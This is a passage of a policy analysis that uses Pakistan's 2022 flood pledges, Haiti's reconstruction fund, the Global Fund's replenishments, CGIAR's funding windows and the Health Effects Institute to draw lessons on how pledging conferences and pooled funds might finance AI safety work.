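Pakistan received the pledged money slowly. It had received $2.8bn by April 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan receives $2.8b in flood relief so far*. ProPakistani's *Pakistan Has Received Less Than Half of Pledged Climate Aid* (2025) cited unnamed sources for a total of $4.9bn as of June 2025, but its two components add up to only about $4.4bn. Official documents from August 2025 give more consistent figures, with $4.69bn received, or 43% of the pledges, of which $2.75bn was for projects and $1.93bn for commodity imports.

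In January 2026 a minister told Pakistan's Senate that the country had received less than half of the total, according to Profit's *Over 80% of international pledges for Pakistan floods were soft loans* (2026). He gave no exact sum. Dar had said in 2023 that the project loans would arrive over three years, and those three years had just ended.

The $2.75bn for projects is about a third of the $8.2bn that Pakistan had asked donors to provide, although the pledges announced at the conference exceeded the request. The share of the request that reached reconstruction was lower than the share of the UN's humanitarian appeals that donors have funded in almost any year.

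The record differs greatly between lenders. These are the ministry's figures for project money in August 2025, from Rana's report of that month.

| Source of funds | Pledged | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | $2.2bn | $1.6bn | 73% |
| United States | $100m | $70m | 70% |
| Islamic Development Bank | $600m | $231m | 39% |
| ADB | $1.6bn | $513m | 32% |
| China and AIIB | $1.1bn | $250m | 23% |
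| Paris Club countries | about $800m | $139m | 17% |

The World Bank, which had approved most of its projects before the Geneva conference, paid the largest share. Everyone else together paid about 29%. This is a problem for organisers who want a conference to raise additional money, because the money most likely to arrive was the least additional. Lenders can start paying sooner for projects they have already designed than for new pledges, for which they still have to find projects.

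Pakistan's government largely accepts this explanation. Sharif was asked in 2023 how soon the pledges would turn into cash, and he said it depended on "us" and on how fast Pakistan could design projects and impress the donors. In August 2025 his next finance minister, Muhammad Aurangzeb, admitted that "we could not come up with investable projects". The problem was also older than the floods. At the time of the conference, 67% of the money in the World Bank's $13bn portfolio in Pakistan was still undrawn.

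Donors bear some of the blame because they set the conditions that a project has to meet. The minister who spoke to the Senate said those conditions and phased payments had limited access to the money. But reluctance among lenders alone would hardly explain the World Bank's record in Pakistan over the same period. The most likely explanation is that Pakistan had too few finished designs and the lenders would not pay without them.

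### Testing the case for a conference

The usual argument for a pledging conference is that it sets a deadline. Ministers and bank presidents put off decisions, and having to name a figure in public forces them to decide. The deadline clearly produced announcements in Geneva. The United States, for example, offered $100m on top of a similar amount it had already committed. The World Bank, however, had announced its contribution four months earlier. No comparable event forced donors to pay, and payment was where the process failed. A second meeting a year later, at which each donor had to report its payments, would have put the same pressure on them to pay.

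Donors also speak in front of their peers, and a small offer may embarrass them. This pressure only helps if the offers are comparable. In Geneva the Islamic Development Bank headed the list with $4.2bn, compared with $100m from the United States, but most of the bank's pledge was credit for oil. Such a ranking rewards donors for making large, vague pledges. The organisers of the Yemen conference required donors to submit their pledges on a written form. Donors could also be required to state on such a form whether the money is a grant, whether they have already announced it, and when they will pay it. AI companies offering model credits should have to provide the same information.

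Pakistan's parliament later got much of this information by asking the ministry for it. Without the ministry's donor-by-donor lists, no one could break down the headline total. This is an advantage of a conference over a series of private negotiations, which would have left no common list to check.

Finally, a conference gives donors one document to fund. Pakistan presented a recovery framework based on the needs assessment, and the World Bank aligned its December projects with it. But the framework set out objectives and priorities, and lenders need specific projects before they can sign contracts. The organisers' summary therefore promised a detailed financing plan, a dedicated fund to pay consultants to prepare projects, and a group of international partners to help Pakistan develop them. The group had met four times by the time Pakistan reported its first $2.8bn, but the shortage of projects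 persisted for at least another year.

For AI safety, this suggests spending money on preparation before the conference. If a proposal for an incident team already includes a named leader, a budget and signed access agreements, the team could start work within weeks of a pledge. A grant to an existing research group needs far less preparation than a road, but new institutions and secure facilities would face much the same delays.

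One conference is not enough to establish what share of pledges donors normally pay, and Pakistan's dependence on project loans makes it unusual. The UN's fund for loss and damage from climate change offers a rough comparison, because its donors pay cash into a common account. By the end of March 2026 they had paid in $456m of the $826m pledged, or 55%, compared with 43% for Pakistan. The fund must then pay the money out to countries. After flash floods in Nepal, it said in October that it had provisionally set aside $21.6m for the country, but it reported no payment.

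### Haiti's partial pool

In Pakistan each lender kept its own money and chose its own projects. Haiti's donors tried to share some of the decisions after the earthquake of January 2010. At a conference in New York that March, they pledged billions of dollars for reconstruction and backed two new bodies. The Interim Haiti Recovery Commission, co-chaired by Haiti's prime minister and former US president Bill Clinton, reviewed and approved projects. The Haiti Reconstruction Fund, with the World Bank as its trustee, held the money donors chose to pool.

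Most donors pooled little of their aid and spent the bulk of it through their own agencies and contractors. The commission could approve a plan for the whole country, but it had to persuade donors to move their money from popular projects to neglected ones.

Even within the pooled fund, donors could state which projects or sectors they preferred to support. A preference is less binding than a formal earmark because the steering committee makes the final decision. But a committee that hopes for a second contribution has good reason to follow the donor's preference.

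The commission's 18-month mandate expired in October 2011, and Haiti's parliament did not renew it, although reconstruction had years to go and donors still had pledges to pay. The pooled fund continued without the body meant to prioritize projects.

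## The Global Fund's three-yearly funding rounds

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria holds a replenishment every three years, so its donors already have a record on their last pledge when they make a new one. Pakistan's donors met once, and no later meeting made them account for what they had paid. The Global Fund has pooled money from governments, foundations and companies since 2002. It now invests up to $5bn a year in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries, according to *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet from the health policy research organisation KFF.

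### One cycle, from request to grant

The Fund begins each round with an "investment case", which sets a target and estimates what the money would achieve. For the eighth round it published the case in February 2025 and asked for $18bn. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* reports the Fund's estimate that the full amount would have prevented roughly 400 million infections between 2027 and 2029.

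The Fund then collected pledges at events in Seville, New York and Berlin before a final summit in Johannesburg on 21 November, which South Africa and the United Kingdom co-hosted. The February edition of the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026), a paper for its board, explains that this rolling campaign let the Fund secure pledges as soon as donors were ready. However, donors felt less urgency. In the next edition, in July 2026, staff concluded that rolling pledges work only with a clear endpoint, because otherwise donors may put off deciding.

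Next, the board works out how much it can promise to countries. It starts with the pledges and adjusts for unused money from earlier grants, running costs and restricted contributions, according to Aidspan, a group that monitors the Fund. In February 2026 the board had $12.64bn in pledges and approved $10.78bn for country grants in 2027–2029 and $260m for "catalytic investments", such as widening access to new health products, allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion* reports.

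A formula divides the money for countries, first by disease. In the seventh cycle, HIV got 50% of the first $12bn, malaria 32% and tuberculosis 18%. The formula then weights each country's share of a disease's cases by its income, so a poorer country gets more for the same number of cases. Suppose $3bn is available for malaria and two countries each have 2% of the cases. Based on cases alone, each would get $60m, but after weighting the poorer one might get $80m and the other $40m. Staff can then adjust the results, for example where other donors already pay for much of the work.

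Each country knows its allocation before it applies. A committee of officials, charities, people living with the diseases and others writes the proposal. The Technical Review Panel, a group of independent experts, recommends the proposal or sends it back for more work. Staff then settle the budget with the government agency or charity that will run the grant, and the board gives final approval.

Countries can also propose work their allocation will not cover. If the panel judges it sound, the Fund adds it to a register of "unfunded quality demand", which totalled $5.7bn in spring 2025, according to Aidspan. Applicants lose little by asking for extra, so the register is an imperfect measure of need. But it avoids the problem that held up Pakistan's reconstruction, because late donors can choose from projects experts have already reviewed. An AI safety fund could cheaply keep a similar register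 of proposals its reviewers approved but its budget could not cover.

### Eight rounds of targets and pledges

The table gives the amounts announced for each round. For the last two rounds, these include pledges made soon after the meeting. The first round covered two years and the others three.

| Round | Target | Pledges | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | $7.1bn | $3.7bn | 52% |
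| Second, 2007 | Several scenarios | $9.7bn | |
| Third, 2010 | $13bn to $20bn | $11.7bn | 59% to 90% |
| Fourth, 2013 | $15bn | $12.0bn | 80% |
| Fifth, 2016 | $13bn | $12.9bn | 99% |
| Sixth, 2019 | $14bn | $14.0bn | 100% |
| Seventh, 2022 | $18bn | $15.7bn | 87% |
| Eighth, 2025 | $18bn | $12.6bn | 70% |

The percentage of its target that the Fund raises is a poor guide to a round's success. Between the fourth and fifth rounds, pledges rose by only $0.9bn, but the Fund cut its target by $2bn, so the percentage raised jumped from 80% to 99%. The seventh round fell short of its target but still raised the largest total in the Fund's history. Money left over from the Fund's COVID-19 programme then brought spending for 2023–2025 up to about $18bn, according to Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact*.

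Donors had pledged $11.34bn by the end of the Johannesburg summit. Japan, the European Commission and others pledged later, and France cut its contribution by 58%. In late January staff expected a final total of $12.885bn, but three weeks later the board had about $12.64bn to work with. The gap to the target was still $5.36bn in October 2026, according to *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

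Nine of the ten leading donors reduced their pledges, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* (2026). Norway's pledge rose from $193.2m to $195.7m, but this was probably an exchange-rate effect, since the Fund says Norway maintained its pledge of 2bn kroner. Private donors pledged a record $1.34bn, including $912m from the Gates Foundation.

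Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, held its own pledging summit in June 2025 and raised just over $9bn of the $11.9bn it wanted for 2026–2030. The US health secretary told the summit that his government would give nothing more until Gavi had regained the public's trust.

### How much donors paid

By the end of March 2026 the Fund had received $11.9bn from the seventh round, or 86% of what it calls adjusted pledges. At the same stage it had received 92% of the sixth round and 95% of the fifth. The 86% figure implies adjusted pledges of about $13.8bn, well below the $15.7bn announced. Donors had paid 76% of the announced figure, still far more than the 43% that Pakistan had received after two and a half years. The Fund asks for cash and already has a system for spending it, whereas Pakistan's lenders had to wait for designs. The Fund's donors also know that it will ask them again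 within three years.

Recipients can still face a sudden shortfall when donors have a better payment record. The Fund allocated $13.1bn to countries for its seventh cycle, then took back $1.43bn because it was unsure what donors would pay, according to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*. That was about 11% of the total, though some countries lost as much as 16%, as Devex's *Global Fund plans to cut $1.4 billion from grants* reports. KFF found that the Trump administration had withheld part of the United States' pledge, even though Congress had approved the money.

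A fund that promises grants based on pledges may have to take some back if donors don't pay. Waiting for the cash would avoid this, but it would leave money idle while people went untreated. An AI safety fund could guarantee the first year of each grant and make the rest conditional on donors' payments, but research groups would then find it harder to offer multi-year jobs.

### One American dollar for every two from others

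For two decades, US law linked the American contribution to everyone else's. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, no US payment could raise the American total above 33% of all contributions to the Fund. If the United States has given *U* and everyone else has given *O*, the rule requires

*U* ≤ 0.33 × (*U* + *O*), and therefore *U* ≤ 0.49 × *O*.

So $2 from others permits about $1 from the United States.

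The cap took effect in 2004. Congress had set aside $547m, and other donors had to give $1.11bn to release all of it, according to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper. They fell short, and the government held back $87.8m (Congressional Research Service, 2004), which implies a shortfall of about $178m under the formula. Congress carried the withheld money over to the next year, so the Fund got it late.

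From 2009, US law allowed the government to spend withheld money on its own AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programmes once July had passed. If Germany declined to give $2, the Fund might lose $3, but the US government could still spend its $1 on the same diseases.

Advocates regard the cap as a great success. *The enduring impact of the 1:2 match requirement*, by Friends of the Global Fight, an American group that lobbies for the Fund, credits US support with drawing in $49.5bn from other donors. That figure is everything the others gave, including anything they would have given anyway. The group also argues that a 28% increase in the US pledge in 2022 led Canada, Germany, Japan and the European Commission to raise theirs. It may have done, but a pandemic had also just made infectious disease a priority for those governments.

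There is a further difficulty. The cap rewards other donors only when the United States wants to give more than the law allows. If Congress offers $3bn and others have already given $9bn, another $1bn from Japan unlocks nothing. In the seventh round the incentive was real, at least on paper. Others pledged about $9.7bn, enough to permit roughly $4.8bn of the $6bn American pledge if that round is taken alone. They could have unlocked another $1.2bn but did not give enough to do so. (The legal test used running totals since 2004, so the true sum may differ.)

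The cap expired on 25 March 2025 and, according to KFF, no longer applies unless Congress restores it. The administration first proposed a stricter limit of 20%, or $1 for every $4 from others, and a contribution of $2.4bn over three years, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026). In November it instead pledged $4.6bn and reaffirmed the old ratio of $1 for every $2 from others, according to RESULTS's *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund* (2025). Other donors pledged about $8bn, which at that ratio would permit a US contribution of only about $4bn.

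### Experiments on lead gifts and matching

Historical data cannot separate the effect of the cap from other influences on aid budgets. Economists have run better-controlled tests by randomly assigning people to receive different fundraising letters.

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households to raise money for computers at a university in Florida. They told each household that earlier gifts already covered 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost. Contributions were nearly six times as high when the figure was 67% as when it was 10%. Half the letters also promised a refund if the campaign missed its goal, which is the conditional pledge that Bagnoli and Lipman analysed. The refund raised contributions by about 20%, far less than the increase from having most of the money already raised.

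*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested matching on about 50,000 previous donors to an American non-profit. A third got an ordinary letter. The rest learned that another donor would add $1, $2 or $3 to every $1 they gave. Offering a match raised the money given per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself, and the chance of a gift by 22%. The $2 and $3 matches had no larger effect than the $1 match.

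These results don't show whether people respond to the match itself or just to the news that somebody rich supports the cause. Huck and Rasul (2011) separated the two effects in *Matched Fundraising*. They wrote to 14,000 people who regularly attended the Bavarian State Opera and asked them to support a project for children. Some heard nothing about other donors, some heard that a donor had already given €60,000, and some heard that the donor's money would match their own gifts.

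| Letter | Average gift, without the match |
|---|---|
| No mention of another donor | €74 |
| A donor has given €60,000 | €132 |
| The donor adds €0.50 to each €1 | €101 |
| The donor adds €1 to each €1 | €92 |

Similar proportions of people responded to each letter. Matching brought in more than the plain letter, but some people evidently gave less of their own money because of the match. If the lead donor is willing to give the €60,000 anyway, the charity does best by announcing the gift and attaching no conditions.

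The €0.50 match has the same ratio as the American cap. When officials wanted a lower cap, Friends of the Global Fight's *Maintaining the U.S. Share of Global Fund Financing Is Critical* (2019) cited studies suggesting that matches below $1 for $2 draw in noticeably less money. The experiments in Munich and America did not test ratios that low. But over the range they covered, a more generous match did not increase what donors themselves gave, which is reason to doubt that the exact ratio matters much.

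None of these experiments involved a government or a company, and the sizes of the effects surely do not carry over. A government considering $1bn can change whether a project goes ahead, unlike a person who sends €100 to an opera house, and it may hold back if it expects the United States to cover the gap. Governments also have their own health experts, so they learn less about the Fund's quality from someone else's large gift. However, a match may help an official more than a private donor, because she can tell her finance ministry that each dollar brings in another 50 cents.

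The finding that early money attracts more is the most likely to carry over. It fits Fink and Redaelli's evidence that donor governments gave emergency aid more readily where others had given. It would also make sense in AI safety, because a finance ministry has little ability to judge a research programme and might reasonably take an expert funder's lead gift as a sign of quality. The case for having the lead funder match other contributions is weaker, and the same doubt applies to matching pledges among AI safety philanthropists. A company considering a contribution might also care less about the match ratio than about whether its competitors are paying.

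### Did the Fund add money?

A replenishment can raise billions but add little to total health funding if donors take the money from their other health programmes. *Study Raises Questions About Measurement of 'Additionality'* (Garg, Evans and colleagues, 2012) examined HIV funding in Honduras, Rwanda and Thailand. All three governments increased their own HIV spending as outside money grew. Other donors tended to cut their HIV funding in countries where the Fund was paying more, or to move it to other areas of health. Some of the Fund's HIV money therefore freed up aid for other purposes. That may have been sensible, but it means the Fund's grants overstate the increase in HIV spending. The study covers only three countries and stresses how hard additional money is to measure.

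Recipient governments can also cut their own health spending when they receive aid. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010) estimated that each $1 of health aid to a government reduced its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. The estimate covers all health aid, not just the Fund's, and Batniji and Bendavid (2012) found that it depended heavily on outliers. The Fund requires countries to contribute their own money, which should limit such cuts if the Fund can check their accounts.

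The latest round is only weak evidence that governments protected the Fund from aid cuts. Aid from the main donor governments fell by 23% between 2024 and 2025, while announced pledges to the Fund fell by 19% from the seventh round to the eighth. These figures are hardly comparable, because the first is a one-year fall in payments and the second is a fall in three-year pledges. If governments did protect the Fund, they may have done so by cutting other health programmes more deeply, in which case the replenishment did not preserve health aid overall.

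On this evidence, the Fund probably raised total spending on its three diseases, but by less than it handed out.

### Who decides

The Fund's board has 20 voting seats, divided into two halves. One half has eight seats for groups of donor governments, one for private foundations and one for companies. The other has seven seats for groups of recipient countries, two for charities and one for communities affected by the diseases. If the board cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes in each half, so any four members of either half can block it when everyone votes. The United States has provided about a third of the money and has one seat.

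Money still helps donors get a vote. South Korea pledged $100m in the eighth round and now qualifies to join a voting group, the first donor to do so since 2006.

Donors also have power that does not depend on votes, and recipients have no equivalent. For most of the period from 2010 to 2025, US law withheld 20% of the American contribution until the secretary of state certified that the Fund had met a list of conditions. Several concerned openness, such as publishing the inspector general's reports, and another required the Fund to keep to programmes directly related to HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The law also set up a "shadow" panel of American officials to review the proposals that countries sent to the Fund.

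Sridhar and Woods (2013) complain more broadly in *Trojan Multilateralism* that donors have moved health money from the general budgets of bodies such as the World Health Organization, where every member state has a say, into special-purpose funds. These funds have narrow mandates and depend on voluntary contributions that donors can reduce if they dislike the results. Such a fund may look like international cooperation while serving the priorities of the governments that pay for it.

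Defenders of the Fund can point out that countries write their own proposals, that independent experts review them, and that recipients can block any decision. These powers give countries real choices. A ministry can choose between bed nets and testing kits, for example, or between paying a charity and paying its own clinics. But it cannot spend the grant on maternal health, even if that is the greater need. Sridhar and Woods are therefore most persuasive about the range of work a fund will consider. Country-led proposals are a good answer to the charge that donors dictate everything within that range.

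Earmarking could narrow that choice further. For the eighth cycle, private donors restricted $306m to catalytic investments, more than the $260m the board allotted to those investments from general funds. In October 2026 the board approved a Malaria Impact Accelerator to attract additional restricted contributions for malaria, according to the Global Fund (2026). The accelerator may bring in donors who would not otherwise give. But if existing donors use it to redirect their ordinary contributions, there will be less money to allocate by formula, and HIV and tuberculosis programmes will receive less.

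## Two pooled research funds: CGIAR and the Health Effects Institute

Donors to the Global Fund can agree fairly easily that malaria is worth treating, but research donors have to agree on which questions are worth studying, and few want a committee to decide that for them. CGIAR has spent decades trying to persuade donors to fund a common programme of agricultural research, yet they still earmark most of the money they give. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from a regulator and the companies it regulates, and limits the control either has over how that money is used.

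### The bargain behind CGIAR

In the 1960s the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up research centres in poor countries to breed better rice, wheat and maize. The first new varieties raised yields so quickly that the foundations wanted more centres than they could afford, and in 1971 a wider group of donors formed CGIAR to share the cost.

McCalla (2014), an agricultural economist, describes how CGIAR was originally funded and run in *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?*. The World Bank and USAID, the American aid agency, made long-term commitments that at times covered 35% of the network's costs. The centres hired their own scientists and took independent scientific advice. Aid officials paid for the research but did not set its agenda. McCalla regards this as one of the founders' best ideas, because aid agencies tend to think in short projects while breeding a crop takes many years. He knows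 of no good research organisation that has lasted on project money alone.

The bargain weakened as donors attached more conditions. World Bank evaluators found that restricted contributions had grown to 57% of the total by 2001, and that changes in funding procedures since the mid-1990s had given individual donors more influence over research spending. The gene banks, which then held 600,000 samples of crops and their relatives, ran short of money. They are about as close to a pure public good as research gets, since breeders everywhere can use them, but no donor can claim a gene bank as its own project.

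McCalla harshly criticises the attempts at reform. The network came close to reorganising its centres four times, but each time it added another committee or programme instead. He blames the donors and the World Bank's leadership for not confronting the centres, which fiercely defended their independence. The Gates Foundation helped pay for his paper and then decided not to publish it, but allowed him to publish it.

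### The reform and its windows

In 2008 the donors agreed to a larger reform to integrate the centres' work, reduce bureaucracy and separate the "doers" from the "funders". A new Consortium represented the centres, and the CGIAR Fund represented the donors. According to Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021), the Fund was supposed to harmonise the donors' efforts, raise more money and make funding steadier.

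A donor with $10m could now choose between several channels:

- **Window 1** pays for the whole research portfolio, and a council divides the money.
- **Window 2** pays for a programme the donor chooses, such as one on rice.
- **Window 3** passes through the common account to a centre or project the donor chooses.
- **Bilateral** money goes straight from the donor to a centre under a separate contract.

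Only Window 1 gives a common body real control over priorities. Window 2 contributions are earmarked for a shared programme. CGIAR counts Windows 1 and 2 as pooled funding. Window 3 money is held in a shared account, but the donor has already decided how to spend it.

During a second reform, known as One CGIAR, the network abolished Window 2 and let donors earmark Window 1 money for particular initiatives. It restored Window 2 in 2025. The Window 1 figures for the years in between therefore include earmarked money.

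### How much the donors pooled

Total funding did rise after the first reform. *Final Report from the Mid-Term Review Panel of the CGIAR Reform* (2014) says that donors had doubled it in five years. But the panel does not attribute the increase to pooling. A spike in food prices in 2007 and 2008 had just made agriculture a priority for many governments, so they might have given more to the centres even under the old system.

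CGIAR's 2023 financial report gives the clearest breakdown by channel. Its figures count money when the centres record it as revenue, which may be after donors pay it.

| Channel | 2022 | Share | 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | $236m | 31% | $302m | 35% |
| Window 3 | $181m | 23% | $208m | 24% |
| Bilateral | $337m | 44% | $320m | 37% |
| Other | $17m | 2% | $40m | 5% |
| Total | $771m | | $870m | |

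Donors' payments into the pooled windows were flat at about $190m a year from 2019 to 2021, then rose to $281m in 2022 and $323m in 2023. CGIAR credits the growth to a new fundraising campaign, with regular pledging, that began in 2021. The European Commission joined the pool after finding a way to contribute to a trust fund managed by the World Bank, which its rules had previously prevented. But some of the growth may have come from donors switching channels. Payments through Window 3 fell by $70m in 2023, and total payments into the trust fund fell by 5% while the pooled part grew by 15%.

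CGIAR announced a target of 50% pooled funding for the One CGIAR reform after its main funders agreed to it. The network never came close in these years. For 2024, CGIAR (2024) budgeted $308m of new Window 1 contributions. This was a little under a third of its total budget that year, which was about $1bn according to the Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026).

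The pool then shrank. In 2025 CGIAR had about $220m for its shared programmes, down from the $289m it had expected at the start of the year. Cuts to American aid probably explain much of the shortfall, since USAID had supported the network from the beginning. In December, CGIAR (2025) approved a 2026 budget that assumed $202m of new money in Windows 1 and 2, a third less than in the 2025 budget.

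In the same budget, CGIAR hardly changed its forecast for the other channels. It charges donors 2% towards its central costs, and expected the charge to raise $9.7m from Window 3 and bilateral money in 2026, compared with $9.8m in the 2025 budget. At 2%, $9.7m implies contributions of about $485m, though the true figure is probably higher because some grants are exempt. On these numbers, the pooled windows would supply at most 29% of contributions in 2026, and money with no earmark would supply about 15%. The forecast for direct grants may be too high. But if these forecasts are roughly right, pooling did not protect CGIAR's shared programmes from cuts, and may have left them more exposed than the centres' own projects.

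By April 2026 CGIAR expected $229m for its programmes, $52m more than in the approved budget (Milach and Sundstrom, 2026, *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio*). Donors had earmarked $46m of the increase.

To avoid promising money it will not receive, CGIAR takes 5% off pledges that donors have not yet confirmed in writing, another 4% off if they are in foreign currencies, and 15% off money that is still under discussion. The Global Fund could have used this sensible precaution before it had to take back grants. But discounts based on past payments are little use when a large donor changes its policy. CGIAR had discounted its expected income for 2025 and still spent only about 77% of that year's budget.

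### Who set the research agenda

The 2014 review panel had been asked how to increase the pooled share, but it advised CGIAR to concentrate on raising total funding instead. It thought donors had failed to agree on the windows because each was "sovereign" and had its own priorities, and it saw no sign that this would change. The advice was probably realistic, but it meant accepting that the reform would not give the network control of its own agenda.

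In the 2025 allocations, the programme on farming landscapes received $18.8m from the pooled windows, and donors had earmarked all of it. The nutrition programme received $15.1m, of which only $30,000 was unearmarked. The council could approve the overall plan, but the size of these programmes depended on how much donors chose to earmark for them.

For 2026 CGIAR's managers tried to set budgets afresh. They first guaranteed money for the gene banks and three support services, according to a planning paper by CGIAR (2025). They then estimated how much good each of the other programmes would do by 2040 and used the unearmarked money to bring its budget towards a proportionate share, with a floor of 60% of the previous year's amount. Programmes popular with donors would therefore get less from Window 1. The centres proposed more than $400m of work, but the initial budget could fund $177m.

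The extra money that arrived in the spring partly undid this ranking. The budget for training and capacity building more than tripled, from $2.2m to $7.1m, although nobody had decided to raise its priority that much. The climate programme got nothing extra. The programme on sustainable farming got a fifth more than planned but was still 26% below its 2025 level.

CGIAR's broad strategy, like earmarking, makes it harder to set clear priorities. The Crawford Fund and its American partner, the Food Security Leadership Council, both run by longstanding CGIAR supporters, complain that the strategy has eight science programmes, another programme for "scaling", three "accelerators" and five "impact areas" covering 13 concepts. They want the network to concentrate on farm productivity, and they ask each donor to give at least 75% of its regular contribution as general support. The two requests are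 linked, because a donor has little reason to give general support if the strategy would let CGIAR spend it on almost anything.

A 2020 opinion article published by IPS News raised the opposite objection, that a single board with new powers over the agenda would weaken regional research and strengthen the most powerful donors. It cited an analysis that found CGIAR programmes met, on average, less than 20% of the indicators for an ecological approach to farming. A central board might well neglect such work. But the 2025 and 2026 budgets suggest that donors exert more power by earmarking than by voting, and keeping the board weak does not stop them from earmarking.

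CGIAR is considering offering council votes to attract funding. Mendes (2025), in *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, proposes giving a council seat to every funder whose contributions pass a threshold. Pooled and multi-year contributions would count for more, and the proposal would remove the current limit of 15 voting members and five temporary ones. This might persuade a donor just below the threshold to give more. It would also enlarge the council and allocate seats by the size of contributions rather than by who understands or uses the research.

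### Why donors hold back from a pool

CGIAR set up a working group on incentives in 2025, and the group began with the problem that pooled funding limits donors' ability to focus on what interests them. A government that must show its parliament results in one country or on one crop can more easily defend a project that carries the government's name.

CGIAR has made this worse by charging its most flexible donors more. The 2% contribution from every channel does not cover the network's central costs, so Window 1 makes up the difference. Of the $104m of unearmarked money expected for 2026, $84.5m was for the research programmes and the rest, almost a fifth, was for central costs. A donor that earmarks its gift avoids most of these costs but benefits from the same council, evaluators and fundraisers. Mendes recommends revising the 2% charge because keeping it at that level could use up Window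 1. An AI safety fund should charge earmarked and general contributions the same share of its overheads from the start.

In *Voluntary Contributions to United Charities* (1992), the economist Marc Bilodeau identified a subtler problem. A united charity collects money and divides it among several causes. Donors can also give to a cause directly, but the charity can respond by giving that cause less. Donors who foresee this know they cannot change the final division much.

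For example, suppose a pool holds $80m and its board wants to split all available money equally between gene banks and livestock research. A donor who cares only about gene banks gives them $10m directly. There is now $90m in total, so the board wants each cause to have $45m. It gives $35m from the pool to the gene banks and $45m to livestock research. The donor has spent $10m to increase the gene banks' budget by $5m, from $40m to $45m.

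More generally, if the board wants a cause to have a share *s* of all the money, each extra $1 given directly to that cause increases its budget by only *s* dollars. A donor therefore has to give 1/*s* dollars to add $1, which is $2 with two equal causes and $10 with ten. A donor who would give $1 to add $1 of gene-bank work may decide not to give at all.

The board can do this only while it has enough money to take away. If the direct gift is *D* and the pool is *P*, the board can restore its preferred split as long as

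*D* ≤ *s*(*D* + *P*), and therefore *D* ≤ *sP*/(1 − *s*).

In the example, the limit is $80m. A donor that gave the gene banks $100m would leave them with more than half of the $180m total, even if the board gave its entire pool to livestock. Only a very large donor can therefore escape the board's control.

The budget for CGIAR's gene banks works the same way. The gene banks were guaranteed $26.5m for 2026. In the December plan, $6.5m of this came from earmarked contributions and $20.0m from Window 1. By April, expected earmarked contributions had fallen by $1.6m, and Window 1 had made up the full difference. The guarantee protected the gene banks, as intended, but it also means that a donor who had given an extra $1m for gene banks at the planning stage would in effect have given $1m to the rest of the portfolio.

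The network seems to have recognised the danger. Under its rules for 2026, a programme receives unexpected earmarked money in full, with no cut to its Window 1 funding. This makes earmarking attractive again but undermines the ranking that the managers had just drawn up, because a fund cannot fully enforce its own priorities while promising each donor that its earmark will change them.

In *Directed Giving Enhances Voluntary Giving to Government* (2015), Sherry Li, Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Tara Brown gave laboratory participants real money that they could keep or donate to government. Participants gave more when they could direct their gift to a particular public function.

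Eckel, David Herberich and Jonathan Meer then tried the idea on actual donors in *A Field Experiment on Directed Giving at a Public University* (2017). Some graduates received a request to support the university's general fund. Others could also direct some or all of their gift to the college where they had studied. The option did not make people more likely to give. Donors who were offered it gave more, though hardly any of them used it.

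If that result held for pooled funds, they could offer donors a choice, raise more and still keep most of the money flexible. CGIAR's experience suggests that it does not hold for governments, which have had the choice for years and use it heavily. A graduate making a small gift may simply like being asked, whereas an aid ministry employs staff to choose programmes. Companies and foundations that fund AI safety also employ such staff, and would probably behave more like the ministry.

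### How the Health Effects Institute separates money from results

The sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) have a stronger interest in what the research finds than CGIAR's donors, who mostly want to influence which research happens. HEI was founded in 1980 and is based in Boston. Its core funding comes in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor vehicle manufacturers. If a study shows that exhaust fumes are more harmful than people thought, the EPA has grounds for stricter rules and the manufacturers may have to redesign their engines. Before HEI existed, each side could dismiss the other's studies as biased.

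Equal funding helps because neither side can claim that the other paid for the result it wanted. But the two sponsors could still press for changes to different studies, or agree to avoid an awkward subject, so HEI has further protections at each stage.

An independent board governs the institute. Its first chairman, Archibald Cox, was well known for resisting pressure as a prosecutor during the Watergate scandal, when President Nixon had him dismissed. The sponsors can suggest research topics but do not choose the scientists.

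HEI's research committee, made up of outside experts, decides which studies to commission and oversees them. A separate review committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, assesses each one when it ends. This separation matters because people who chose a project and oversaw it for years will want it to succeed. HEI publishes the scientists' report with the reviewers' commentary whatever the result, so a sponsor cannot suppress a finding it dislikes, and readers can see where the reviewers thought the evidence was weak. The institute takes no position on what the rules should be.

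### The reanalysis of the Six Cities and cancer society studies

HEI's best-known test came from two studies it had not commissioned. In the first, published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The second, published in 1995, used American Cancer Society data on more than 550,000 adults and found that the death rate was 17% higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

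The EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not want to release their records, but refusing all outside checks would have looked bad. So Harvard and the cancer society turned to HEI, which both they and their critics might accept.

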